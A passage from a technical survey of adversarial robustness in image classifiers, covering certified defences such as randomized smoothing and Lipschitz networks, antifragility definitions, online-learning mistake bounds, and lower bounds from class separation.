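Part of the first jump came from better mathematics, because the original proof for PixelDP gave a much smaller radius than the vote justified. Carlini and colleagues made the last jump without training anything new for ImageNet. They ran each noisy copy once through an existing diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and then labelled the result with an existing classifier. That classifier's clean accuracy was 88.6% on its own, about six points higher than that of the smoothed version.

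On CIFAR-10, they also adapted the classifier, which had already been trained on a larger collection, to the cleaned-up pictures. The earlier training made little difference to the certified figure, since a network trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8%.

The gains disappear at larger radii. With σ = 0.25, the ImageNet system certifies nothing at a radius of 1, because of the cap. With σ = 0.5, it certifies 54.3% of pictures at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 77.1%. At a radius of 3, it needs σ = 1 and certifies 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when a picture is very noisy, the diffusion model fills in details that belong to another class.

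Lipschitz networks have improved more recently, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest results for this approach in its comparison. Work on these networks commonly uses a smaller ℓ2 radius, 36/255 or about 0.14. At this radius on CIFAR-10, LipNeXt raised the best certified accuracy without generated training pictures from 70.6% in 2025 to 73.2%. With generated pictures and 512 million parameters, its certified accuracy was 81.7% and its clean accuracy was 92.7%. The same network's certified accuracy was 55.8% at a radius of 0.42.

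On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of pictures at a radius of 0.14, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. Another network of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, certified 22.4% at that radius, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The 2022 smoothing result at a radius of 1 is more than twice as high, but its guarantee is probabilistic, it covers a sample of 1,000 pictures, and its classifier was trained on additional data.

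Small size seems to have limited Lipschitz networks, as one would expect if fitting data smoothly takes many parameters. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers also helped, but only up to 64. Larger networks can do worse when data is limited. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, doubling the width raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 but lowered it at 0.42, from 45.9% to 43.3%.

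### The dimension barrier and the cost of voting

All these results are for ℓ2 changes, and smoothing does much worse in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker who moves each of d values by ε makes a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. A guarantee against the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on a 224 × 224 image. Even with a unanimous vote, the larger image would need noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

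Better analysis of Gaussian noise can't remove this barrier, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote alone guarantees robustness within the ℓ2 ball and nowhere outside it. Other kinds of noise don't help much either. Blum, Dick, Manoj and Zhang proved in 2020 that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must have a variance of order dε² in nearly every pixel value, so the noise obscures the picture as d grows.

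The problem is less severe at higher resolution than this suggests. If each pixel becomes four identical ones, as in Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, averaging the four halves the noise, so the picture tolerates twice the σ. The ℓ2 radius and √d both double, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This partly holds for real high-resolution pictures, because neighbouring pixels are similar. But the required radius is already a problem on CIFAR-10, where it is 1.74. Carlini and colleagues certified only 35.5% of pictures there at a radius of 1.

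The barrier applies to smoothing but not to every certificate. A network can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm itself, for example when each unit computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a stored point. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues used such a network to certify 40.06% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. The best uncertified model that Brau and colleagues cite has a measured robust accuracy of 74%.

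Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture on one graphics card. Carlini and colleagues could denoise and classify 825 CIFAR-10 pictures a second on a faster card, so 100,000 noisy copies of one picture took about two minutes. At that rate, certifying the full test set of 10,000 pictures would take one card about two weeks. Most researchers therefore test on 1,000 pictures or fewer.

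Predicting a class without certifying it takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds to make an ImageNet prediction with 100 copies, but it abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make abstention more likely with a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote almost tied. The system may then return no class, but it won't return a wrong one, except with the small stated probability.

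*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method calculates how noise spreads through a locally linear approximation of the model, so it needs fewer samples.

Hu and colleagues object that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate can be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%, and lowering this probability takes many more noisy copies. The first point is fair if a guarantee has to be absolute, but the second seems overstated. With 100,000 unanimous votes, cutting the allowed failure rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the cap only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depended on the confidence level. Computing time is a more serious drawback.

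### Trees, nearest neighbours and monotone detectors

Some classifiers are easier to certify than deep networks because their structure is simpler. A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is value 12 above 0.5?" and gives an answer at the end of each branch. Each branch covers a box-shaped region of inputs, and an ℓ∞ budget defines a box around the input. To certify a tree's answer exactly, we only need to check whether every region that overlaps the input's box has the same answer.

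Accurate tree methods usually add up the scores of hundreds of trees, which brings back the problem of too many combinations. Stumps, which are trees with a single question, avoid this problem. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change each input value independently. We can therefore group the stumps by the value they use, find the worst change for each group, and add up the resulting scores. Andriushchenko and Hein showed in 2019 that this gives the exact worst case quickly, and derived a bound for larger trees that is also fast to compute.

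Training can make trees more robust by placing cuts at values that few examples are close to. If many examples have a value between 0.48 and 0.52, an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move them all across a cut at 0.5. A cut in an emptier range is safer, but it may separate the classes less well. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees had a certified accuracy of 87.5% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but only 25.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A tree that splits on individual pixel values classifies photographs poorly even without an attacker, so this approach is better suited to tables of measurements.

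A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. Suppose the closest example is at distance 3 and the closest one with a different label is at distance 5. A change of length r can increase the first distance by at most r and reduce the second by at most r, so no change shorter than 1 can alter the label. In any norm, the guaranteed radius is half the difference between the two distances.

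A single mislabelled or unusual example can make the method give wrong answers for inputs near it. A vote among the k nearest examples helps, but k may have to be very large. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved in 2018 that the vote becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, this is about 41,000 of the 50,000 training pictures for CIFAR-10. The result of a vote that large would depend very little on the picture being classified. They also proposed a less demanding method that keeps a single neighbour but deletes training examples until those with different labels are a minimum distance apart. This lowers accuracy where the classes are close together. For photographs, raw pixel distance is also a poor guide to what a picture shows, so the certified answer is often wrong.

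Malware detectors allow a different kind of guarantee, which doesn't limit the size of the change. Malware authors can easily add harmless content to a program, but removing the harmful parts would stop it from doing damage. Suppose a detector flags any program with a score above 0. The malicious parts of a program add 3 points, and each harmless-looking piece of text subtracts 0.5. Adding seven such pieces lowers the score to −0.5, so the detector doesn't flag the program.

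Adding content to a program can never lower the score a monotone detector gives it. A program that the detector catches will therefore still be caught no matter how much its author adds, and this guarantee doesn't require checking each program separately.

This guarantee requires the detector to ignore real evidence that a program is harmless. Incer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner tested a monotone detector in 2018 on more than a million programs. It caught 62% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs, and its detection rate was about 13% lower than an unrestricted detector's. The guarantee also depends on the choice of features. It covers an attacker who can only add to the features the detector uses, but not one who rewrites the malicious code so that those features disappear.

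### Attackers outside the proved set

*Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure. One reason for doubt is that attackers can make changes that the proof doesn't cover. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a person. But if neighbouring values typically differ by 5% of their range, the shift has an ℓ2 length of about 19 on a 224 × 224 picture, almost 40 times the radius of 0.5.

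An attacker can also make the certificate misleading. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein showed this in 2020 with smooth changes to colour and brightness that were large in the ℓ2 norm but hard to notice. The altered pictures ended up far inside the region of a wrong class, so the certified classifier mislabelled them and still certified them. The proof was correct, but it only guaranteed that pictures close to the altered one would get the same wrong label. A certificate therefore doesn't show that nobody has tampered with the picture.

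Defenders of this view can reply that every security guarantee depends on a threat model, and that a proof at least establishes how the classifier behaves within that model. Designers can also choose the set of changes to match what attackers can do, as they do for added content with monotone detectors. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that give the number of edits a classifier can withstand, a measure closer to how people alter text than Euclidean distance is.

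Proofs can also be useful when there is no attacker. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness and verifiability among the main challenges for machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars, while leaving cybersecurity out of its scope. If engineers know how large a sensor's errors can be, they can ask for a proof that covers errors up to that size.

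The reply is strongest when someone can write down the relevant set of changes, as with sensor errors or content added to a program. For photographs, nobody has a mathematical description of all the changes that leave the true label the same. An ℓ2 ball contains only a small part of them, and today's certified radii are small.

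## The view that systems should gain from attacks: antifragility

A certificate covers a stated set of changes, and an attacker can use changes outside that set. Supporters of antifragility expect some attacks to succeed against any defence, and they want each successful attack to leave the system better prepared for the next. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, coined the term because he knew of no word for the opposite of fragile. It describes things that get stronger under stress, as muscles do with exercise.

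### Four responses to the same attack

Suppose a company's image classifier labels 90% of pictures correctly until an attacker uses a new method against it. A month later, the attacker uses the same method on new pictures. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented figures.

| System | Before | First attack | Between attacks | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 90% | 10% | 60% | 5% |
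| Robust | 90% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| Resilient | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Antifragile | 90% | 10% | 90% | 70% |

The fragile system never fully recovers, perhaps because wrong answers have entered records it relies on. The attack barely affects the robust system. The resilient and antifragile systems look the same until the second attack, so we can't tell which kind a system is by watching it recover from the first. The robust system performs better than the antifragile one throughout, at least against this attack.

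*Beyond Resilience* (Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft's heat shield, which protects the craft by burning away. The shield is no stronger afterwards and needs replacing.

A fixed classifier cannot gain from an attack because its parameters don't change while it is in use. A picture that fools it once will fool it again. To achieve the behavior in the last row of the table, someone has to notice the wrong answers, find the right labels, retrain the model and deploy the new version. Antifragility is therefore a property of the classifier together with the process that retrains it. Some systems build in part of that process by writing to a memory while in use and consulting it later.

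### Convex and concave responses

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, define fragility by how much a system suffers when its surroundings become more variable. Pick a level K below which an outcome counts as a disaster. Let Ω be the centre of the outcomes, and let s⁻ be the average shortfall below Ω, counting anything above it as zero. The part of the shortfall that comes from disasters is

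$$\xi = \int_{-\infty}^{K} (\Omega - x)\, f(x)\, dx$$

where f is the density of the outcomes x. Fragility is the rate at which ξ rises with s⁻. If the outcomes follow a bell curve and K is two standard deviations below the centre, making the curve 10% wider raises ξ by 56%.

We rarely know f, but we can observe how the system responds to stress. Taleb and Douady prove that this kind of fragility is associated with a concave response, in which harm grows faster than stress. A coffee cup survives a thousand light knocks but breaks under one knock a thousand times as hard. With a convex response, each further unit of stress does less harm than the last, or more good.

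Here are two systems whose performance is 16 with no stress and 0 at a stress of 4:

| Response to stress x | Steady stress of 2 | Stress alternating between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Concave: 16 − x² | 12 | 11 |
| Convex: (4 − x)² | 4 | 5 |

The average stress is 2 in both columns, so the variation alone lowers the concave system's average performance by a point and raises the convex system's by a point. But the convex system performs worse than the concave one at every stress level between 0 and 4, and it performs worse under any stress than under none. A system with a convex response does better under uneven stress than under even stress with the same average, but it does not necessarily benefit from stress.

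An undefended classifier can pass the convexity test for this reason. The ordinary network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 95.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 0% when every picture was attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the attacker instead alternates between no attack and a budget of 1, the average budget is still 0.5, but accuracy is about 48%. The network "gains" only because the attacker uses twice the necessary budget on half the pictures and nothing on the rest.

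Taleb and Douady's full definition is stricter, since it also requires that the system not be fragile on the side of losses. Flowerday and colleagues add a comparison of before and after. For a system with configuration θ, performance U and random stress S, they require both of these to be positive:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[U(\theta, S)] - U(\theta, \mathbb{E}[S]) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G = U(\Phi(\theta, s), s) - U(\theta, s)$$

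J measures the gain from variation, as in the table. Φ is any change people or software make to the system after a shock s, and G is how much better the changed system performs under the same stress. In the paper's worked example, the stress is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. Performance is 1 − 0.3s² before the change and 1 + 0.2s² after it, so J rises from −0.025 to 0.017. At a stress of 0.4, G is 0.08.

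They also say that the change must not be tuned to the particular shock that prompted it. This rules out retraining a classifier on the pictures that fooled it and then testing it on those same pictures. A system can be antifragile towards one family of shocks and fragile towards another.

### Definitions based on regret

*Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) defines antifragility for online learning, in which a system makes a decision in every round, then learns how good it was. Regret is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Dynamic regret compares the system with the best sequence of choices instead. Suppose a spam filter makes 150 mistakes in a year, and the best single rule would have made 100. The filter's regret is 50. If spammers kept changing tactics and using the best rule for each month would have led to 20 mistakes in total, its dynamic regret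 is 130.

Jin's definition concerns environments in which the best choice can change every K rounds. Let V measure this variability, for example by the total distance the best choice moves. A system is antifragile of order K if its dynamic regret is h(V), where h is a strictly concave function that never exceeds V. If h(V) is √V, then raising V from 100 to 400 raises the regret from 10 to 20. Such a system still does worse as variability grows, but less than proportionally, which is a much weaker property than getting better because of stress.

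A sufficiently unpredictable opponent can prevent even this. Jin cites a proof by Zhang, Lu and Zhou that an adversary can force dynamic regret of order √(T(1 + V)) over T rounds. If the best choice keeps moving at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T and so does this regret, so the learner's average regret per round never shrinks to zero. Jin replies that real environments are more regular. They may drift smoothly or switch between a few hidden states, and a learner can exploit such patterns. But Jin also warns that assuming smoothness and predictability may exclude "black swans", the rare and unforeseen events that the approach is meant to handle. The assumption may also fail for attackers, who have every reason to be unpredictable.

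Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, apply regret to a whole community of developers. At each stage t, the community has a picture of the world, including the attacks it believes possible, and builds the system that would be best if that picture were right. The robustness gap Δ(t) is how much worse this system does in the real world than the best possible one. The average gap over T stages is

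$$R(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(t)$$

The system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows and fragile if R(T) rises. Jin and Lee doubt that R(T) stays constant for many systems, because new threats accumulate unless someone deals with them.

This definition is too easy to satisfy. If the gap is 0.5 at the first stage and 0.2 at every later one, the average gap falls from 0.50 to 0.35, 0.30 and 0.275, and keeps falling, although nothing has improved since the second stage. A system that improves for reasons unrelated to attacks also qualifies. Nobody knows the best possible system for the real world, so Jin and Lee allow a comparison with the best one the community could feasibly build.

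They also argue that large gaps are inevitable. Their theorem shows that in any world with at least three states, an agent that acts over two or more steps would choose a disastrous policy if it held certain mistaken beliefs. This shows only that disaster is possible, and the theorem doesn't cover one-step decisions such as labelling a single picture. The history of the field is better evidence, since adversarial examples surprised researchers, as did several later kinds of attack, including altered physical objects and backdoors hidden in training data.

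### Proposed mechanisms and claimed examples

The idea of adding learning to recovery is at least a decade older than these definitions. *Antifragility = Elasticity + Resilience + Machine Learning* (2014) conjectured that antifragile systems are those that learn while they stretch and recover. Jin's list of ways to build one borrows from many parts of machine learning:

- forecasting how the environment will change, instead of only reacting to it
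- training on many related tasks, so that the system adapts to a new one after a few examples
- keeping a varied stock of solutions, so that another is ready when the usual one fails
- deliberately attacking the system during training, as a kind of vaccination

Jin and Lee mostly propose organisational changes. They recommend that developers keep testing a system after release, attack copies of it in a sandbox where failures do no damage, and update benchmarks with new attacks rather than keep them fixed. They also suggest a public register of AI vulnerabilities, like the one for ordinary software, so that laboratories can learn from each other's failures.

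Proponents of antifragility cite partial successes such as Adversarial NLI, Dynabench and red-teaming cycles. Adversarial NLI is a benchmark for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People write examples that fool the current model, developers train a new model on them, and the next round begins. Dynabench is a platform for collecting such examples. In red-teaming cycles, testers look for ways to make a language model misbehave, and its developers use what they find to improve it.

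These processes use failures to improve models, but Jin and Lee don't claim that they amount to full antifragility. They object that red teaming depends on people, which limits its speed, and that adversarial training tends to fix weaknesses one at a time between versions. They want a process that generalises from each failure to related ones, so that new weaknesses appear less often. Flowerday and colleagues make a similar point about chaos engineering, a practice Netflix made famous, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a running service. Such tests can reveal a weakness, but the service doesn't improve until someone fixes it.

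In 2021, Delseny and colleagues were not aware of any AI model that was antifragile in Taleb's sense. They considered the suggestion that the randomness in ordinary neural-network training might count as antifragility, and called such claims debatable or incomplete. Their white paper dealt with models that finish learning before use, which cannot be antifragile on their own. They agreed that designers should aim for antifragile systems in the long run.

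### How many mistakes a learner has to make

Online learning theory makes precise the hope that a system can learn from its failures. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes the standard game, which Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s. In each round, an adversary picks an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the true label. The labels all follow one rule from a known class, but the learner doesn't know which rule.

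The halving method keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and predicts by majority vote. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the learner discards them. If the learner starts with a million rules and one of them is correct, an adversary can cause at most 19 mistakes, however long the game lasts, because a twentieth would leave less than one rule and the correct rule is never discarded.

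The learner gains from being fooled because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, whereas a correct prediction may eliminate none. An attacker who wants to keep the learner ignorant is therefore better off not causing mistakes.

No method can always make fewer than 19 mistakes. Suppose the million rules are thresholds, each labelling a number positive if the number is at or above some cut-off. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) shows that the adversary can keep splitting the possible cut-offs nearly in half, and its formula gives 19 forced mistakes for a million thresholds. For any set of rules, the Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force whatever the learner does. According to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023), Littlestone proved that some learner without randomness never makes more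 mistakes than this.

For many simple classes, this number is infinite. Suppose the cut-off can be any real number between 0 and 1. The adversary asks about 0.5. If the learner answers "positive", the adversary says "negative", which puts the cut-off above 0.5, and then asks about 0.75. Whatever the learner answers, some remaining cut-off makes it wrong, so the adversary can force a mistake in every round.

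*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses thresholds to show how much a learner's mistakes depend on who chooses the inputs. Thresholds have a VC dimension, which governs learning from random examples, of only 1. If the inputs are random, a learner that guesses the threshold is in the middle of the remaining gap averages fewer than ten mistakes in a million rounds.

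If a class has infinite Littlestone dimension, the adversary can force any number of mistakes it fixes in advance, but the number in each game can still be finite. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) describes classes for which this is true. Whole-number cut-offs are a simple example. A learner can answer "negative" until it sees a number labelled positive, say 1,000, and from then on only a thousand cut-offs are possible. The adversary could have started with a trillion instead, so no single limit holds for every game.

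Computers store numbers with finite precision, so these infinities disappear in practice. A threshold stored in 64 bits has at most 2⁶⁴ possible values, so halving makes at most 64 mistakes. But a neural network with 6 million 32-bit parameters can represent at most 2 to the power of 192 million rules, so the guarantee allows up to 192 million mistakes, nearly 4,000 for every picture in the CIFAR-10 training set. Holding a vote among that many networks would also be infeasible. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* notes that halving is fast for certain structured classes, such as thresholds.

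The guarantee also assumes that one rule in the class classifies every input correctly, attacked or not. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states the halving bound under the same assumption. For photographs, this means assuming that a perfectly robust network of the given size exists.

### Measured gains

Training on adversarial inputs has also improved image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a mix of ordinary and attacked pictures. Their method, AdvProp, gives each kind of picture its own normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. At test time, it uses only the layers for ordinary pictures. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of one large network by 0.7 percentage points. Plain adversarial training usually lowers accuracy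 on ordinary pictures, so the separate layers seem to matter.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often did better after further training on other image datasets.

Both results show that a network can learn something useful from attacked pictures. But the gains were in ordinary accuracy, and the developers made the attacks themselves before anyone used the network. Neither experiment tested whether a deployed system improves after hostile attacks.

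More recent studies have tried to measure antifragility directly, which has proved hard. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026) tested five systems of cooperating language-model agents on banking-risk questions, which they made harder by adding contradictions, clutter, ambiguity and out-of-date figures. The judged quality of the answers fell by between 32% and 35%, yet all five systems qualified as "antifragility-compatible". The label means that the stress inferred from the scores varied more than the stress the researchers had applied. They take this as a sign that a future learning method might be able to learn from this variation, but they state that the label doesn't mean the systems improved. A system that loses a third of its quality under stress is fragile by ordinary standards, and the study did not test whether anything could learn from the variation.

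*RESMETRIC* (2025) compared four systems using an antifragility score based on dips in performance. Unexpectedly, the offline system scored highest and a self-adaptive one lowest, although the self-adaptive one performed better overall. Detecting the dips by another method nearly doubled the offline system's score and reduced two of the others to zero. Because the score depends so heavily on how one defines a dip, it can't yet show which systems gain from stress.

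Flowerday and colleagues studied records of repeated attacks on an industrial control testbed. Later attacks tended to disturb the process less, with a correlation of −0.69 between an attack's place in the sequence and the size of the disturbance. An antifragile system would be expected to show this pattern, but the later attacks may also have been milder or of a different kind. They don't treat the result as proof that the system gained from being attacked.

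### When the first failure is the one that matters

A limit of 19 mistakes is excellent for a spam filter. But the first mistake by a system that controls a car's brakes may kill someone, and later improvement doesn't undo that. Nor does later improvement stop an attacker who needs to get past a malware detector only once.

Proponents accept this. Jin lists further difficulties in safety-critical fields, where regulations may forbid deliberately stressing a system and nobody knows how much stress is safe. Changing one part of a system may disturb others. The proposed answer is to let systems fail where failure does little harm, in simulations and small trials, and to learn as much as possible from past accidents and near misses. Meanwhile, Jin and Lee would keep conventional robustness and certificates as a safety net.

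The answer is sensible, but it gives up part of the original claim. A simulation contains only the attacks someone thought to include, a limitation Jin and Lee themselves criticize in fixed benchmarks. Inviting outsiders to attack a copy of the system helps, because they may think of attacks its developers didn't. But most unforeseen attacks will still happen in the real world, where even the first failure has real consequences.

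### False feedback

A system that learns from attacks also lets attackers influence what it learns. The halving method has no defence against this. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.7 and an attacker gets 0.2 recorded as positive. The learner discards every cut-off above 0.2, including the right one, so this single false label makes it permanently wrong about everything between 0.2 and 0.7. A fixed classifier doesn't have this weakness once it is in use.

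Learners can protect themselves by lowering their trust in a rule instead of discarding it. In the weighted majority method of Littlestone and Warmuth, every rule starts with a weight of 1, and its weight halves each time it disagrees with a reported label. The prediction is a weighted vote. When the vote disagrees with the reported label, rules with at least half the total weight lose half of it, so the total falls to at most three-quarters of what it was. If m labels are false, the correct rule still has a weight of 2⁻ᵐ. Starting from N rules, the number of disagreements M is therefore at most

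$$M \le \frac{m + \log_2 N}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.4\,(m + \log_2 N)$$

With a million rules, tolerating false labels raises the limit from 19 to 48 even when no labels are false. Ten false labels raise it to 72. If attackers supply a fixed share of all the feedback, the number of false labels, m, keeps growing, and so does the limit.

Retraining a neural network on collected failures has no comparable guarantee. People can check the labels first, which is practical for a few thousand pictures but slows the fast, automatic adaptation that Jin and Lee hope for. Jin recommends vetting training data, but mainly to keep out harmful or biased content.

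### Whether antifragility is only online learning

Sceptics can fairly question what the term "antifragility" adds. Since the 1980s, researchers in online learning have studied systems that improve through their mistakes, and dynamic regret is one of the field's standard measures. The halving method would count as antifragile under Jin and Lee's definition, because its average loss falls towards zero after its last mistake.

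Jin and Lee answer that online learners try to limit the damage from a new attack, while an antifragile system uses the attack to extend the range of conditions it can handle, including attacks it has never encountered. This would be a real difference, but their definition requires only that the average gap fall, so for now the two approaches differ in their aims.

An experiment could measure whether a classifier gains from being attacked. Researchers would take two copies of a deployed classifier and retrain one on pictures that had fooled it in use, and the other on the same number of ordinary new pictures. They would then attack both with a method new to both. If the first copy did better, the earlier attacks would have done more than help repair known faults. Adversarial training transfers only to a limited extent from one norm to another, which suggests that any such gain would be modest.

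## Whether natural classes are far enough apart, and what human vision shows

Better training, certificates and learning from attacks can fully succeed only if an accurate and robust classifier exists. The geometric theorems leave this open, because they give no useful bound if the gaps between natural classes are wide enough. To look for such gaps, researchers have measured how far apart differently labelled pictures are. They have also tested people, who seem to be both accurate and robust.

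### The closest pictures with different labels

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four datasets for the closest pictures with different labels, measuring distance with the ℓ∞ norm. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains pictures from some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Closest pair of training pictures | Closest test and training picture | Typical budget |
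|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

An attacker can make two pictures indistinguishable only by changing both into the same third picture, which is possible only if they differ by no more than twice the change allowed to each. The closest two CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes differ by 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel value, and changing each picture by eight levels closes only 16 of those. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with its closest pair 24 levels apart, which is still more than 16.

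The SVHN figure excludes three faulty examples out of 73,257, including a picture that appears twice with different labels. *OCCAM* (2024) also found few such faults in Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, reporting four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 pictures.

Yang and colleagues proved that gaps like these are enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest member. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat by less than r, the changed picture is less than r from the original and more than r from every member of the other classes, so the classifier still answers "cat".

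To use this rule, a learner would need to know the distance to every possible cat picture, but it has only the ones in its training set. A new cat picture may be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. So the proof shows that a robust rule exists for the measured pictures, but not how to learn one that works on new pictures.

Yang and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network withstood a ten-step attack on about 93% of training pictures but only 44% of test pictures. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised TRADES's robust accuracy on test pictures from 48.6% to 52.3% and narrowed the gap between training and test pictures from 43 points to 26.

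They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the data. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed is not a counterexample, because its classes overlap.

### The lowest error any classifier could have

When the budget is large enough for some pictures to conflict, we can calculate how much error the conflicts force on every classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did this for two classes:

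1. Take the same number of pictures from each class.
2. Link any two pictures from different classes that are at most 2ε apart.
3. Pair off as many linked pictures as possible, using each picture only once.

The attacker can change both pictures in a pair, one from each class, into the same picture, so any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. With 2,000 pictures in each class and 400 non-overlapping pairs, every classifier makes at least 400 errors on 4,000 pictures, or 10%.

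The calculation is a case of optimal transport, the problem of finding the best way to move one distribution onto another. Here, the best way is to pair as many pictures as possible with linked pictures from the other class. If C is the share of pairs that are still unlinked, the lowest possible error is (1 − C)/2. In the example, C is 0.8, so the lowest possible error is 0.1. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this error, so nobody can improve the bound for two classes. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also used optimal transport and matching to derive bounds that hold for every classifier.

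Bhagoji and colleagues applied their method to one pair of classes from each of three datasets. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the bound was almost always zero for budgets below 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than chance.

Under the ℓ2 norm, reducing accuracy to chance took much larger perturbations on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart. But adversarial training stopped working once the allowed perturbation exceeded 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST. Small distances between classes therefore don't explain why CIFAR-10 is harder.

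With more than two classes, conflicts can involve several pictures at once. Suppose three equally likely pictures come from three classes, and an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three. A classifier that guesses at random between the two possible classes is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, the classifier has to guess among three classes and is right a third of the time.

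Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the calculation to such cases. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, they found about 3 million conflicting groups of three pictures and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the bound. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, similarly found that on samples of 100 pictures per class, adding conflicts among three classes hardly changed the forced error as long as it was below 30%.

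Dai and colleagues then compared their bounds with the best certified models on a leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, those models had an error of 60% at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2. On MNIST, the error was 27% at 1.52 and 44% at 2. The lower bound on error was zero in all four cases. The comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the bounds describe the best possible fit to the training pictures, while a useful model also has to work on new ones.

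### Why classes can touch when their samples don't

A bound of zero on a sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because widely spaced pictures can come from classes that touch. Suppose the two classes are the northern and southern halves of a sphere, as in an earlier example, here with radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move almost any point to the equator, so every classifier has an error of about 50% under attack.

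If we draw 60,000 random points from this sphere, though, the closest two will be about 1.3 apart, because 60,000 points are very few for a space with so many dimensions. Bhagoji and colleagues' method would then give a lower bound of zero at every budget below 0.6. A test set would look just as well separated from the training set.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole classes but they measured only samples. They argue that close pictures with different labels must be rare because none appear in the test sets, but the sphere shows why this doesn't follow. Their result does show that a robust classifier can fit the labels in these datasets.

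Separation is also easy under the ℓ∞ norm. Two pictures are at least 0.212 apart if a single pixel value differs by 54 levels, and two photographs of the same cat would usually differ by more than that.

There are few natural intermediates between a cat and a truck, and photographs are not spread over a sphere. Handwritten digits do have intermediates, since a sloppy 4 can look much like a 9. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes an experiment in which people named the digits in pictures generated near networks' class boundaries. They agreed on most of the pictures but were divided on others. Some possible digit pictures therefore have no clear label. How much this limits robust accuracy depends on how often people write digits close to those ambiguous ones.

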